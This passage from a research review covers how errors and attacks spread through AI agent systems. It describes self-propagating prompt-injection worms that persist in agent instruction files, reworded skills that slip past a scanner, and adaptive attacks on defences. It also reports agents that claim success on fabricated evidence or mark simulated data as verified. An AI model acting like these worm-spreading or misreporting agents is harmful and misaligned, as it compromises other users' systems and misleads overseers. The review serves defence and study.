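Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and these are harder to follow in real time. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that better tools are necessary, but warn that explanations can increase trust without improving judgement. This warning is supported by the finding that, when users missed errors, those with the new browser interface were more confident than the others.

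However, some of the earlier results suggest that working with AI does not always weaken people's judgement. In the dot experiment, people's own estimates became more accurate when they worked with an accurate algorithm, and Berger and colleagues found signs that people use AI better when they learn the correct answers. Adaptation may therefore depend on whether reviewers learn the results of what they approve. For example, a programmer soon notices a deleted file but may never learn that an agent guessed a price.

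#### Possible remedies

Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular breaks, rotating people between tasks, practising the work without AI, and grouping related actions so a person can review them together. They also suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, which should stop the agent's answer from influencing theirs on that case. This may not prevent slower changes, because Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered first and their answers still drifted over 300 trials.

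Another suggestion is to plant known errors in the agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. An organisation could temporarily move reviewers who miss several to other work. Such checks are also workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance.

### Human review in deployed agents

Companies rely heavily on people to check their agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by Pan and colleagues, found that 74% of the practitioners it surveyed used human evaluation, 52% used a language model as a judge, and 39% combined a model with human checks. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and examined 20 cases in detail, and that 68% of the agents in production ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene.

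The 74% includes people who test an agent during development, so it does not mean that people check three-quarters of agents' output. In some of the detailed cases, an expert approved each action before it took effect. In others, a model scored its confidence in each answer, and people reviewed the uncertain answers and a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because a model with the same blind spots as the agent may give a wrong answer a high confidence score.

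A limit of ten steps restricts how far an error can spread before someone can see it. By the chain formula, 40% of ten-step runs contain an error if the error rate is 5% per step, and about 10% do if it is 1%. The reviewer of a more reliable agent therefore has fewer errors to find, but also sees many more correct runs in a row and may get into the habit of approving without looking. The survey measured how many organisations use human review, but not how many errors the reviewers catch.

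*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes ways to check whether people review an AI agent's proposals carefully before approving them. An organisation can measure how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows them what an action would do. It can also plant incorrect proposals to see whether reviewers catch them, and block those proposals before they take effect. If reviewers approve everything, the agent has more autonomy in practice than company policy allows. Planted mistakes may be easier to catch than the agent's own, as in other fault-injection tests.

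## Security experiments on attacks that spread between agents

An attacker can deliberately cause an error and design it to spread. In security experiments, researchers attack a closed test system and measure how far the attack gets. The experiments below concern attacks that pass from one agent to the next, as a computer worm passes between machines.

These attacks extend prompt injection from one agent to several. Each agent reads the others' output in the same context as its own instructions, so an attacker who controls what one agent writes can give orders to the next, and those orders can include passing the message on. Such an attack has three stages:

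1. **Entry.** An agent reads text that the attacker wrote, for example in a chat message or on a web page.
2. **Persistence.** The agent saves the text, or its own version of it, somewhere it will read again.
3. **Onward transmission.** The agent sends the text to other agents, and the stages repeat.

Without the second stage, the attack ends when the agent's context does. Without the third, it stays in one agent.

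In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that attackers can redirect an application built on a language model by planting instructions in material the application retrieves, a method called *indirect prompt injection*. Two attacks from 2024 could also copy themselves. Morris II spread through email assistants, and Prompt Infection spread through messages between agents. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) note that these early attacks did not persist from one session to the next. Their study and another from 2026 added persistence.

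### A worm in a widely used agent framework

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, an open-source framework with more than 40,000 active installations. An OpenClaw agent can run commands on its host computer, browse the web and take part in group chats with people and other agents. Owners can extend it with *skills*, which are packages of instructions and tools from a public marketplace.

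The researchers ran the unmodified software on a private network. They used a script to infect one agent, then let it interact with a second agent without further intervention. The infected agent could send the second a link to a web page, recommend a skill the attacker had published, or ask it directly to copy some text. The attack also included one of three harmful actions, such as collecting information about the host computer.

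A trial counted as a success only if the second agent saved the attack, carried out the harmful action after a restart, and then included the attack in its reply to an ordinary message. This happened in 63% of 2,250 trials. The table gives the success rate for each model and route.

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
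| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super resisted most attacks from web pages and messages but accepted nearly all of those in skills. Installing a skill normally involves following its setup instructions, so a model has less reason to be suspicious of them. Success rates varied less by harmful action (57% to 69%) than by route.

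Allowing the infected agent up to three attempts per trial raised the success rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 90%, so some of the refusals must have been consistent. Even so, a defence that holds on the first attempt may fail on the third.

An agent can also pass on the attack without carrying out its harmful action. Kimi-K2.5 saved the attack in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but ran the harmful action in only 48%, because it often refused the command after the restart. Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers", and an owner who watches only for harmful commands would not notice them.

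### Files that an agent reads at every start

A language model does not remember earlier sessions, so the framework loads text files, including the agent's standing instructions and notes, into its context at the start of each one. In OpenClaw, the agent can edit these files, and the framework loads them without checking where each line came from. If an agent copies a stranger's message into its standing instructions, the framework loads that message in the next session with the same authority as the owner's rules.

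In 90 further trials, Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times. The attack was still in the file after every restart. The agents carried out the harmful action after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route.

Accidental errors can persist in the same way. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) uses one category for information that an agent saves and later trusts, whether an attacker influenced it or it was merely unverified.

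Zha and Wang studied a related weakness in three agent frameworks, left unnamed because the developers were still working on fixes. Many frameworks wake an agent at regular intervals to check a list of pending tasks. If an attack reaches that list, the next scheduled check feeds it to the model without further action by any person or attacker. The agent may then post the attack in a shared channel, where other agents read it.

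In each framework, the attack spread over three hops from a single message. It also spread over three hops across different frameworks, and the attackers did not have to adapt it to each one. In one test, an agent with few permissions passed the attack to an agent that could run programs, which used its greater permissions to carry out the attacker's instructions.

Zha and Wang report that both models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, complied 100% of the time. But they do not say how many trials they ran, and both models are small and have since been replaced by their developers. The results show that this kind of spread is possible, but they can't be used to reliably estimate how often it succeeds.

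#### Why reading can be riskier than writing

Zha and Wang argue that when a system includes agents, reading can become the main threat to its integrity. Computer security traditionally gives that role to writing, because writing changes data, and treats reading mainly as a threat to confidentiality. A hostile sentence in a file does nothing until a model reads it, but it can then influence every action the model chooses. In the vocabulary of dependable computing, writing the sentence to the file leaves a dormant fault, which is activated when the model reads it.

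They describe the dangerous pattern as a sequence of three events:

*W*(*f*, *t*₁) → *R*(*f*, *t*₂) → *A*(*t*₃), with *t*₁ < *t*₂ < *t*₃

First, text that an attacker has influenced enters file *f* (*W*). Later, the model reads the file (*R*). Then the agent does something that could cause harm or spread the attack, such as sending a message (*A*). Days may pass between the first two events, so a filter that examines each turn separately can miss the connection.

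A read is dangerous in this way only if the model sees the file's contents. Zha and Wang call this an *exposed* read. In an *opaque* read, the hostile sentence never reaches the model, for example because an ordinary program checks the file's format and reports only "valid" or "invalid".

The claim that reading is riskier comes from this analysis, not from an experiment comparing the harm from reads and writes. Writing still matters, because the attack could not persist when Zha and Wang stopped the agent from writing files. The argument is more useful as a reason to check files when an agent reads them as well as when it writes them.

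Where the attack text entered the context also mattered. Zha and Wang found 31 files and other stored items that could carry an attack. The framework loaded 26 of them as if they were part of a user's request and five as part of the system prompt. Models complied more often with attacks loaded as part of a user's request, perhaps because they treat a request as a direct order and the system prompt as background. Zha and Wang give no figures for this difference. Attacks can also work through the system prompt, which is where the files in the OpenClaw experiment were loaded.

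### Copies that fade

An agent that passes on a message may summarise or rephrase it, so an attack spreading between agents can lose the parts that made it work, whereas a worm in ordinary software copies itself exactly.

Zhang and colleagues measured this loss by letting infections spread for up to five hops, with 30 chains for each route. A link or a recommended skill leads every agent to the same original text, whereas a model has to write a direct message anew at each hop.

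| Route | What each agent passes on | Success per hop | Average length of chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | A recommendation of the same package | 96% | 4.8 hops |
| Web page | The same link | 86% | 4.1 hops |
| Direct message | The model's own copy of the text | 74% | 3.0 hops |

In the direct messages, the instructions became vaguer with each copy, and an order from a coordinator could turn into a suggestion from a peer. The experiments on framed claims showed how much agents respond to apparent authority, so the loss of that authority alone would make later agents less likely to comply.

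The test allowed at most five hops. Because the 30 skill chains averaged 4.8 hops, at least 23 of them must have reached the fifth, and those chains might have continued in a longer test.

Rewording can also help the attacker, because a filter that looks for an exact string will miss a paraphrase. Zha and Wang searched automatically for wordings that keep their effect after a model summarises or compresses them. These survived better than ordinary wordings, though exact details still tended to disappear. Designers therefore can't rely on summaries to remove attacks from messages.

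### How an attack differs from an accident

The conditions that help an attack spread also help accidental errors spread. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists three risk factors for accidental cascades: agents hand over work in free-form prose, they share a model and therefore its blind spots, and they lose track of the overall goal, so nobody checks the result against it. An attacker can exploit all three and can also choose the error and where and when it enters.

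- **Content.** An accidental error rarely contains instructions to copy itself. It spreads because other agents find it believable or useful. A worm tells each agent to pass it on, so its transmission rate depends partly on how well the attacker has written it.
- **Place.** In the OpenClaw experiment, the success rate was 82% through skills and 51% through web pages. An attacker who knows this will publish a skill. An accidental error is just as likely to begin on the safer route.
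- **Time.** An attacker can try again after a refusal, or leave text in a file until a scheduled task reads it.

Because of these choices, a test with random errors can't set an upper limit on an attacker's success rate. Suppose a system has 20 places where an error could enter, and 19 of them block every error while one lets every error through. A test that picks places at random will show a failure rate of about 5%, but an attacker who finds the weak place will succeed every time.

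Conversely, tests that use only attacks miss failures that happen without an attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of agent-related failures and demonstrated weaknesses, 92 of which involved no input from an attacker. It compares this collection with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 prompt-injection cases that all begin with an attacker's instruction. An agent could pass every case and still delete a database by mistake. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, but this finding doesn't especially favor such products.

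### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to add a warning to the agent's instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested warnings that OpenClaw users had published, on four of the five models. Without a warning, the attack succeeded 65% of the time. General advice to be careful lowered this to 55%, and a rule to treat outside content as data, not instructions, lowered it to 53%. Rules protecting the agent's configuration files lowered it to 37%.

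Even the strongest warning often failed because it was in the same file as the attack. The model treated the two as equally authoritative and tended to follow the attack because its steps were more specific. Attacks through skills still succeeded 50% of the time.

OpenClaw also has controls that do not depend on the model's judgement. One restricts which commands an agent can run. Another runs the agent's tools in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the working environment that the system discards after the session. The table shows how often each stage of the attack succeeded.

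| Control | Agent saves the attack | Harmful action runs | Agent passes it on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands did little to stop the worm from spreading, although the last column makes the first two controls look very different and the last two look equal. The restriction created asymptomatic carriers, and the attack could become harmful again if an owner relaxed the restriction or the attacker chose an action that needed no command. The sandbox stopped the spread because the agent's changes to its configuration never reached the real files.

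The sandbox would presumably also discard useful changes that an agent makes to its own instructions. Zhang and colleagues do not report how it affected ordinary work. They found it in none of the 82 readable, publicly posted OpenClaw configuration files they examined. Three files restricted commands and 51 required callers to authenticate themselves, but authentication doesn't stop an attack that arrives in a conversation the agent has already joined. People who publish their configurations may not be typical users. Inconvenience may explain some of the neglect. One user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on command approvals before choosing a weaker setting.

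Zha and Wang found that removing an agent's permission to send messages stopped it from spreading the attack, and removing its permission to write files stopped it from saving the attack, but removing only one left the other action possible. Removing both permissions stopped the attack but also prevented the agent from doing its normal work.

#### Tracking where text came from

Zha and Wang's own defence tries to keep more of an agent's abilities by restricting them only after the agent has read something suspect. The surrounding software, not the model, enforces four rules:

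1. The agent cannot change the files that define its identity and security policy.
2. If an outsider may have influenced a file, the model cannot read it while the agent still has the power to take high-risk actions. Ordinary programs can still check the file.
3. The agent can propose new long-term memories, but the software accepts only short-lived, low-authority entries in a fixed format.
4. After reading a web page, an email or another agent's message, the agent can still summarise and analyse, but it cannot send messages or run programs without approval.

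They prove that these rules prevent an attack from completing the write, read and action sequence. The proof assumes that the software detects every exposed read and high-risk action, that suspect files never lose their labels, and that the software blocks high-risk actions by a contaminated agent. But the fourth rule lets a person approve these actions, in which case the guarantee depends on that person's judgement.

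In one of the three frameworks, the defence blocked every attack that Zha and Wang had demonstrated. They say that legitimate work continued normally, but they withheld measurements of how much the defence slows the agent down. The number of approval requests may be a bigger problem than the slowdown, because agents read outside material constantly and Turan's simulation suggests that a reviewer who receives too many requests catches fewer dangerous actions. The rules also don't ensure that the agent's answers are true, so an agent that has read a false web page can still write a false summary for its user.

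#### Attackers who adapt

An *adaptive* attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences that depend on how developers arrange the model's context. One marks which text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted by an automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. People working by hand found 265 successful attacks against the first defence and 178 against the second.

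A defense that lets 1% of attacks succeed is weak protection against an attacker who can keep trying, even one who learns nothing from failed attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds after *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 95% after 300. An attacker who learns from each failure should usually need fewer attempts.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study of eight defences against indirect prompt injection, in which adaptive attacks got past all of them.

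In a smaller example from the worm studies, Zhang and colleagues tried their attack on Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework that scans skills for dangerous patterns before installing them. The scanner blocked the original skills every time. After the researchers reworked them, all three versions passed the scan without a warning, and the attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials. With the same model, attacks through skills succeeded 91% of the time in OpenClaw. The rate was lower in Hermes partly because it loads the full text of a skill only when the agent needs it.

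Zhang and colleagues used fixed wordings when they tested the warnings in OpenClaw, so an adaptive attacker would probably succeed more than 37% of the time against the strongest warning. The sandbox should hold up better because it doesn't matter how persuasive the attack is if the agent's edits never reach the real configuration. To defeat it, an attacker would need a flaw in the sandbox or a way around it.

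### Compromise and cascade in the OWASP list

In December 2025, OWASP, an organisation known for its lists of common software security risks, published a list for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces its ten categories. Several cover how an attacker first gains influence, such as by changing an agent's goal, poisoning its memory or forging messages between agents. Another, *cascading failures*, covers what happens as a problem spreads. The list also includes attacks on human reviewers, for instance with polished explanations that persuade them to approve a harmful action.

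Kumar and colleagues turned the categories into rules for classifying their records. An agent's goal has been hijacked if an attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to do. A failure is cascading if a fault spreads from its origin to other agents, sessions or workflows. A worm meets both definitions. A hijacked agent that deletes one user's files and then stops has been compromised but has not caused a cascade. If one agent misreads a price and five others place orders based on it, there is a cascade without any attack.

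Removing a malicious skill from the marketplace closes the point of entry, but agents that have already installed it keep their altered configuration files and can still infect others. Each owner has to clean their own agent separately.

The boundary of the cascading category is not entirely clear. Kumar and colleagues' rule counts any spread beyond the origin. According to SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents*, OWASP describes a cascade as the amplification of an initial defect into system-wide impact. An error that passes from one agent to one other would count under the first description but probably not under the second. A record can also belong to more than one category, and the 451 records within the list's scope received an average of 2.14 categories each.

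### From laboratory rates to attacks in the wild

Hostile instructions exist on the public web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed instructions aimed at AI systems on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. The true number may be higher because the search looked for known phrases. Website operators had added about 81% of the instructions, many of which were meant to detect AI bots or stop them from using a site's content, not to harm users.

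Khodayari and colleagues also tested instructions of this kind on 13 models that were summarising web pages. Models obeyed at most 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, and 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the page's structure was preserved. These rates are much lower than the 63% in the OpenClaw experiment, but the tasks were different. The web instructions were mostly crude and repetitive (54 templates accounted for 95% of them), and each had only one chance to affect a summary, while the OpenClaw worm could hold a conversation and try again. The survey did not cover attacks that spread between agents, so it does not show how common they are.

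The OpenClaw test system was more favourable to a worm than a real group chat would be. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary messages would compete for an agent's attention, people might notice a strange request, and some owners would have changed the default settings. Chat services may also shorten or block messages. The researchers expect a real worm to spread more slowly and succeed less often per hop.

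Their projection for 40,000 agents leaves out most of these differences. It assumes that each infected agent meets five others in every cycle and infects them at the rate measured in the laboratory. If owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, infection settles at 95% to 97% of all agents, depending on the model. If they clean half, it settles at 37% to 58%. As in the contagion model for false claims, the outcome depends on how transmission compares with recovery.

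The number of vulnerable agents that a real agent meets matters as much as the success rate, and neither worm study measured it. At a 63% success rate, an infected agent that contacts five others per cycle would infect about 3.2 of them on average if all were vulnerable, 0.32 if one in ten were, and 0.03 if one in a hundred were. If owners cleaned 5% of infected agents per cycle, the worm would grow in the first two cases and die out in the third.

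## Analyses of recorded agent failures

To study errors that arise naturally, researchers collect traces of failed runs and work backwards from the wrong result to the step where the error entered. They have no record of what each step should have produced, so they have to judge which step introduced the error.

### Two collections of failed runs

Much of this work relies on two public collections. One is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025. It lists 14 failure modes and includes labelled traces from teams of agents. The modes describe symptoms, such as repeating a step, drifting from the task or confirming a wrong answer, and an agent can show one and still succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to runs by three models and found "incorrect verification" in 66% to 94% of each model's failed runs, but also in 14% to 50% of its successful ones.

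The other collection, Who&When, comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 184 failed runs on questions that require looking up real-world facts. For each run, human experts labelled the agent responsible for the failure and the *decisive* step. Of these runs, 126 came from teams of agents that a program had assembled for a single question, and none lasted more than 10 steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team whose orchestrator directs agents for web browsing, files and code, and some lasted more than 100 steps.

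A mistake is decisive if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and the team continued correctly from there. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. Taken literally, this definition makes the first mistake of any kind decisive, even a harmless one, because it assumes that every later step is also correct. In practice, the three annotators looked for the most serious mistake. They judged this by reading the traces, without rerunning the agents, and spent 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per run. Each annotator was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and the three settled these by discussion.

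### How well models find the decisive step

Reading traces takes so long that researchers want models to do it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested several ways of giving the traces to GPT-4o. Averaged over the two kinds of run, the best method for identifying the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for identifying the faulty step was right 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for picking a step at random.

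Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models on part of the same collection. The table gives the best score in each column.

| | Short runs (9 steps on average) | Long runs (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible agent | 67% (Opus 5) | 82% (Opus 5) |
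| Exact step | 52% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 39% (Opus 4.8) |

The percentages imply a test of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so 39% is only 11 runs. A model may also lose points for disagreeing with a label that the annotators were unsure about.

Finding the exact step that caused a failure matters less when a developer only wants to know which part of a system to repair first. Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that all three of their methods scored poorly on individual runs but correctly identified the agent that most often caused failures in Magentic-One.

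Small models trained for the task can score even higher. *ASCon* (2026) reports scores of 82% for identifying the agent and 64% for identifying the step on its main benchmark. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows that a model can score well without comparing the faulty step with the rest of the run. The paper examines newer benchmarks, some of which contain planted errors. In 311 runs of a text-game agent, a word-counting classifier that read each step in isolation found every planted error, while GPT-4.1 found 59%.

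The method of planting errors in those runs left an even easier clue, because it removed the agent's written reasoning from all later steps. The last step with reasoning was therefore nearly always the faulty one, and models trained on the labels scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, these models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while the models they tested without this training lost at most 9.

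A second benchmark mixed planted and natural errors. The word-counting classifier found 66% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones. This supports the earlier concern that planted errors can be easier to catch. However, the comparison is confounded by task type, because all the failures in programming tasks were planted and most of those in agentic tasks were natural. Among the agentic tasks alone, the gap between the classifier's detection rates for planted and natural errors fell from 46 points to 12, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

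### Ninety-five failures traced to their origin

Identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step does not show how the error spread or who could have stopped it. Wang and colleagues recorded this for 95 failed runs, 88 from Who&When and 7 from the MAST traces. For each run, a language model read the complete trace and looked for the earliest fault whose consequences led to the final failure. It then recorded where the error spread, whether anything in the trace contradicted it, and how the agents responded.

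In the Who&When runs, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through, or about step 6 of a 33-step run. Across all 95 runs, the largest group of faults (42%) were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up. For example, some agents gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real access key, and the tool reported success. In 10 runs, the teams started with a damaged or substituted task description, so the agents doing the work never saw the real question.

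The table shows what happened between the fault and the failure.

| What the trace contained | Runs (of 95) |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the error before the failure | 68 (72%) |
| An agent acting on that evidence | 7 |
| An agent, tool or verifier flagging that something was wrong | 29 (31%) |
| A response, such as a retry or a new plan | 34 |
| A response that removed part of the wrong state | 4 |
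| A response that removed all of it | 0 |

In 60 of the 68 runs with contradicting evidence (88%), an agent received the evidence and did nothing about it. No agent mentioned the evidence in 41 of these runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

The zero in the last row follows from how Wang and colleagues selected faults. They chose the fault in each run because its consequences reached the failure, so they could not have chosen one that the agents had fully repaired. The four partial repairs and the unused evidence are more informative, because the selection rule did not determine them in advance.

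#### Why a new plan kept the old belief

Magentic-One's orchestrator keeps a progress record and makes a new plan when it detects that the team of agents is stuck in a loop. It often detected loops, but the new plan usually changed only the team's next actions. The mistaken assumption that had caused the loop remained, and the team ended up in a similar loop again.

Suppose an agent wrongly notes that a museum publishes its ticket prices on its events page. It opens the page five times and finds no prices. The progress record shows the repetition but not the reason for it. Because the context still lists the false note as a fact, the new plan is to use the search box on the events page. To break the loop, the orchestrator would have to identify the assumption behind the first plan and check it against the website.

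The same problem limits rollback. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the plan, the task description or the stopping rule was itself faulty, so the restored agent would have followed it again.

They also judged which other safeguards could have reached the error. An independent model that reads the evidence the agents ignored could have done so in 74% of runs, a fixed statement of the task's requirements in 67%, and a fresh check of beliefs against the outside world in 43%. For made-up facts, they considered refusing to store any claim without a source the most direct safeguard. These percentages only measure where a safeguard could have looked. In the earlier tests, independent checkers often failed to find the first mistake, which suggests that a real one would stop the error in far fewer than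 74% of runs.

#### Answers that no agent wrote

Wang and colleagues repeatedly found the same failure while reading the Magentic-One runs. The model provider's content filter rejected one of the orchestrator's requests, which crashed the run, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A text search of all 184 Who&When runs found the crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) and in none of the others. The software printed such an answer in 25 of the 26 crashed runs.

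Human annotators blamed the orchestrator for 4 of those 25 failures and another agent, usually the web-browsing agent, for the other 21. These labels could be right, since an agent may have made a serious mistake before the crash. But the crash prevented any later correction, and correcting the mistake would not have saved the run if the filter had still rejected the request. Wang and colleagues warn that a method that learns to attribute failures to the web-browsing agent would score well on these runs without finding the cause of the final answer. They recommend reporting such runs separately.

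Runs with the same MAST symptom label can also have different original faults. Wang and colleagues labelled 44 runs "incorrect verification". The original fault was a wrong decision in 16, a fabrication in 16, a damaged handover in 6, a misread observation in 4 and a defective task description in 2. A stricter verifier would have needed to check something different in each group.

#### How reliable the labels are

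The finding about crashes comes from a text search that anyone can repeat. The other findings depend on annotations by a version of the language model Claude. Wang and colleagues did not measure its agreement with human annotators using the same instructions. The model rated its own confidence as high for only 38 runs.

They compared the model's choices with the decisive steps marked in Who&When, which the model had not used. The two matched exactly in 40 of 88 runs and were within one step of each other in 52. The model chose an earlier step in 37 runs, usually because the plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the decisive step acted on. It chose a later step in 11 runs. In most of those, the agents had repaired the mistake that the human annotators marked, and a different one caused the failure. These differences show that the question of where an error entered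 can have more than one reasonable answer.

The annotator also knew that every run had failed, and evidence is easier to recognise in hindsight. Nobody reran the agents with the proposed safeguards. All the tasks ran in sandboxes, and in 92 runs no action touched a shared or outside system. The sample therefore can't show how often an error leaves lasting damage, like the renamed account in the first section.

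### How long an error stays out of sight

A larger study of programming agents had people check the labels. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, analysed 1,794 runs by seven models in three harnesses, all on the same 89 command-line tasks. Of these, 1,184 failed. For each failure, they marked three points:

- **Decisive error.** The mistake that determined the eventual failure, at a median of step 7.
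- **Lock-in.** The point after which the agent never got back on course, at about step 12.
- **First visible sign.** The first output that revealed a problem, at about step 16, in runs that produced one.

The typical failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error came about a quarter of the way through, slightly later than in Wang and colleagues' sample.

In one run, the agent had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without printing an error, so the agent assumed it had worked. It then built the whole site in the wrong folder and saw no error message until step 23, when it tried to save the work to the repository.

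Both studies therefore find that errors start early and surface late, but their delays are not comparable. Wang and colleagues measured the delay up to the step where the system gave its wrong answer or stopped. That step is normally near the end of a run, which partly explains their median delay of 0.67 of the run. Zhao and colleagues measured up to the first visible sign of the error, which can come much sooner. They also found that there was often little time to fix an error, with a median of one step between a decisive error and lock-in, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. Lock-in means only that the agent did not recover, and a different agent might have.

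To test whether the early evidence is usable in real time, Zhao and colleagues had another model read only the beginnings of 600 runs and predict whether each was already past lock-in. Of its alarms, 82% were correct. However, it detected only 18% of the runs that were past lock-in when given just the task's name, and 29% when also given the main requirements. Its typical alarm came at lock-in, so it gave no advance warning. A judge that watches a run as it happens may therefore get much less from the unused evidence than Wang and colleagues' annotator did.

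After lock-in, 82% of the failed runs continued instead of stopping promptly. In 24%, the agent mostly tried to repair the wrong problem, and these attempts took 39% of all wasted steps. Wang and colleagues saw the same behaviour in Magentic-One's new plans, where the agents knew something was wrong but kept a mistaken idea of what it was. In 26% of failures, the agent at some point claimed success on fabricated evidence, usually once the run was already lost.

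Two people reviewed the labels for every failed run and agreed closely (at least 0.94 for the three points, where 1 is perfect). But both started from the same draft by a language model, which may have made their answers more similar. The agents used models from 2025, and better ones have since come out, so the rates may not hold for current agents.

### What failures alone cannot show

Zhao and colleagues also examined the 610 successful runs and found that 71% of them, about 433, had recovered from at least one error. A collection of only failed runs would have left these out.

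The rate at which agents correct errors is the number of corrected errors divided by the number of all errors. Suppose agents make one serious mistake in each of 100 runs and correct 80 of these mistakes, so that 80 runs succeed and 20 fail. A dataset of only the failed runs would contain 20 mistakes and no corrections, the same as if the agents had made only 20 mistakes and corrected none. Adding more failed runs doesn't help, because the missing corrections are in the successful ones. A failed run can contain a corrected mistake, as the 11 disputed cases in Who&When show, but such runs are a poor sample of corrected mistakes because something else went wrong in them.

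In Zhao and colleagues' data, agents recovered in roughly 27% of the runs in which a serious error occurred (433 of 1,617). This is a share of runs, not of errors, and the double review covered only the failed runs. Signs of trouble were about equally common in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. Responding may have saved the successful runs, or easier tasks may have made both response and success more likely.

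Methods that learn from correct and incorrect runs together can treat correction as a possible outcome of every message. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, introduce one called Interaction-Effect Propagation (IE-Prop). It estimates the probability that each agent in a finished run was wrong:

*r* = σ(*b* + Σₚ((1 − *r*ₚ)*c*ₚ + *r*ₚ*w*ₚ))

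Here *b* is the risk suggested by the agent's own output, such as its stated uncertainty, and *r*ₚ is the estimated risk for each agent *p* that sent it a message. A trained model uses the message and the reply to produce two adjustments, *c*ₚ for the case where the sender was right and *w*ₚ for the case where it was wrong. All the terms except *r*ₚ are in log-odds, and σ converts their sum into a probability.

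Suppose *b* is −1, which alone would mean a 27% risk, and the sender was wrong with probability 0.9. If the receiver adopted the sender's answer, the adjustments might be *c* = −0.5 and *w* = 1.5, which would raise the receiver's risk to 57%. If the receiver rejected the answer, the adjustments might be *c* = 1 and *w* = −0.5, which would lower the risk to 21%. By contrast, in the contagion model described earlier, an extra source that holds a false claim can only make the receiver more likely to adopt that claim.

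Ganguly and colleagues tested IE-Prop on teams of four agents that answered mathematics, medical and web-based questions. They scored it by how often it assigned a higher risk to a wrong final answer than to a right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. IE-Prop improved on the baseline by about 0.05 on average. Carrying risk forward over several steps added about 0.03 for agents arranged in chains. IE-Prop scored close to chance with the smallest model on medical questions. In some settings, an older method that treats every upstream error as harmful did better.

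The agents ran on models with at most 4 billion parameters, so the gains may differ in size with larger models. Training also requires knowing whether each agent's answer was right, which is easy for a multiple-choice question but hard for a plan or a web search. IE-Prop needs the receiver's reply to score a message, so it can help operators choose which finished runs to review or repeat, but it cannot stop an error before the next agent reads it.

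## Incidents in deployed and test systems

Most of the failures in the previous section happened in sandboxes, where a wrong action harmed nobody. This section covers incidents, in which an error causes damage during real use or escapes from a test, and investigators trace how it happened afterwards. The cases are a car crash, a deleted database, a laboratory trial of live agents, and two sets of cybersecurity tests in which AI models broke into the systems of real organisations.

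### The Tempe crash

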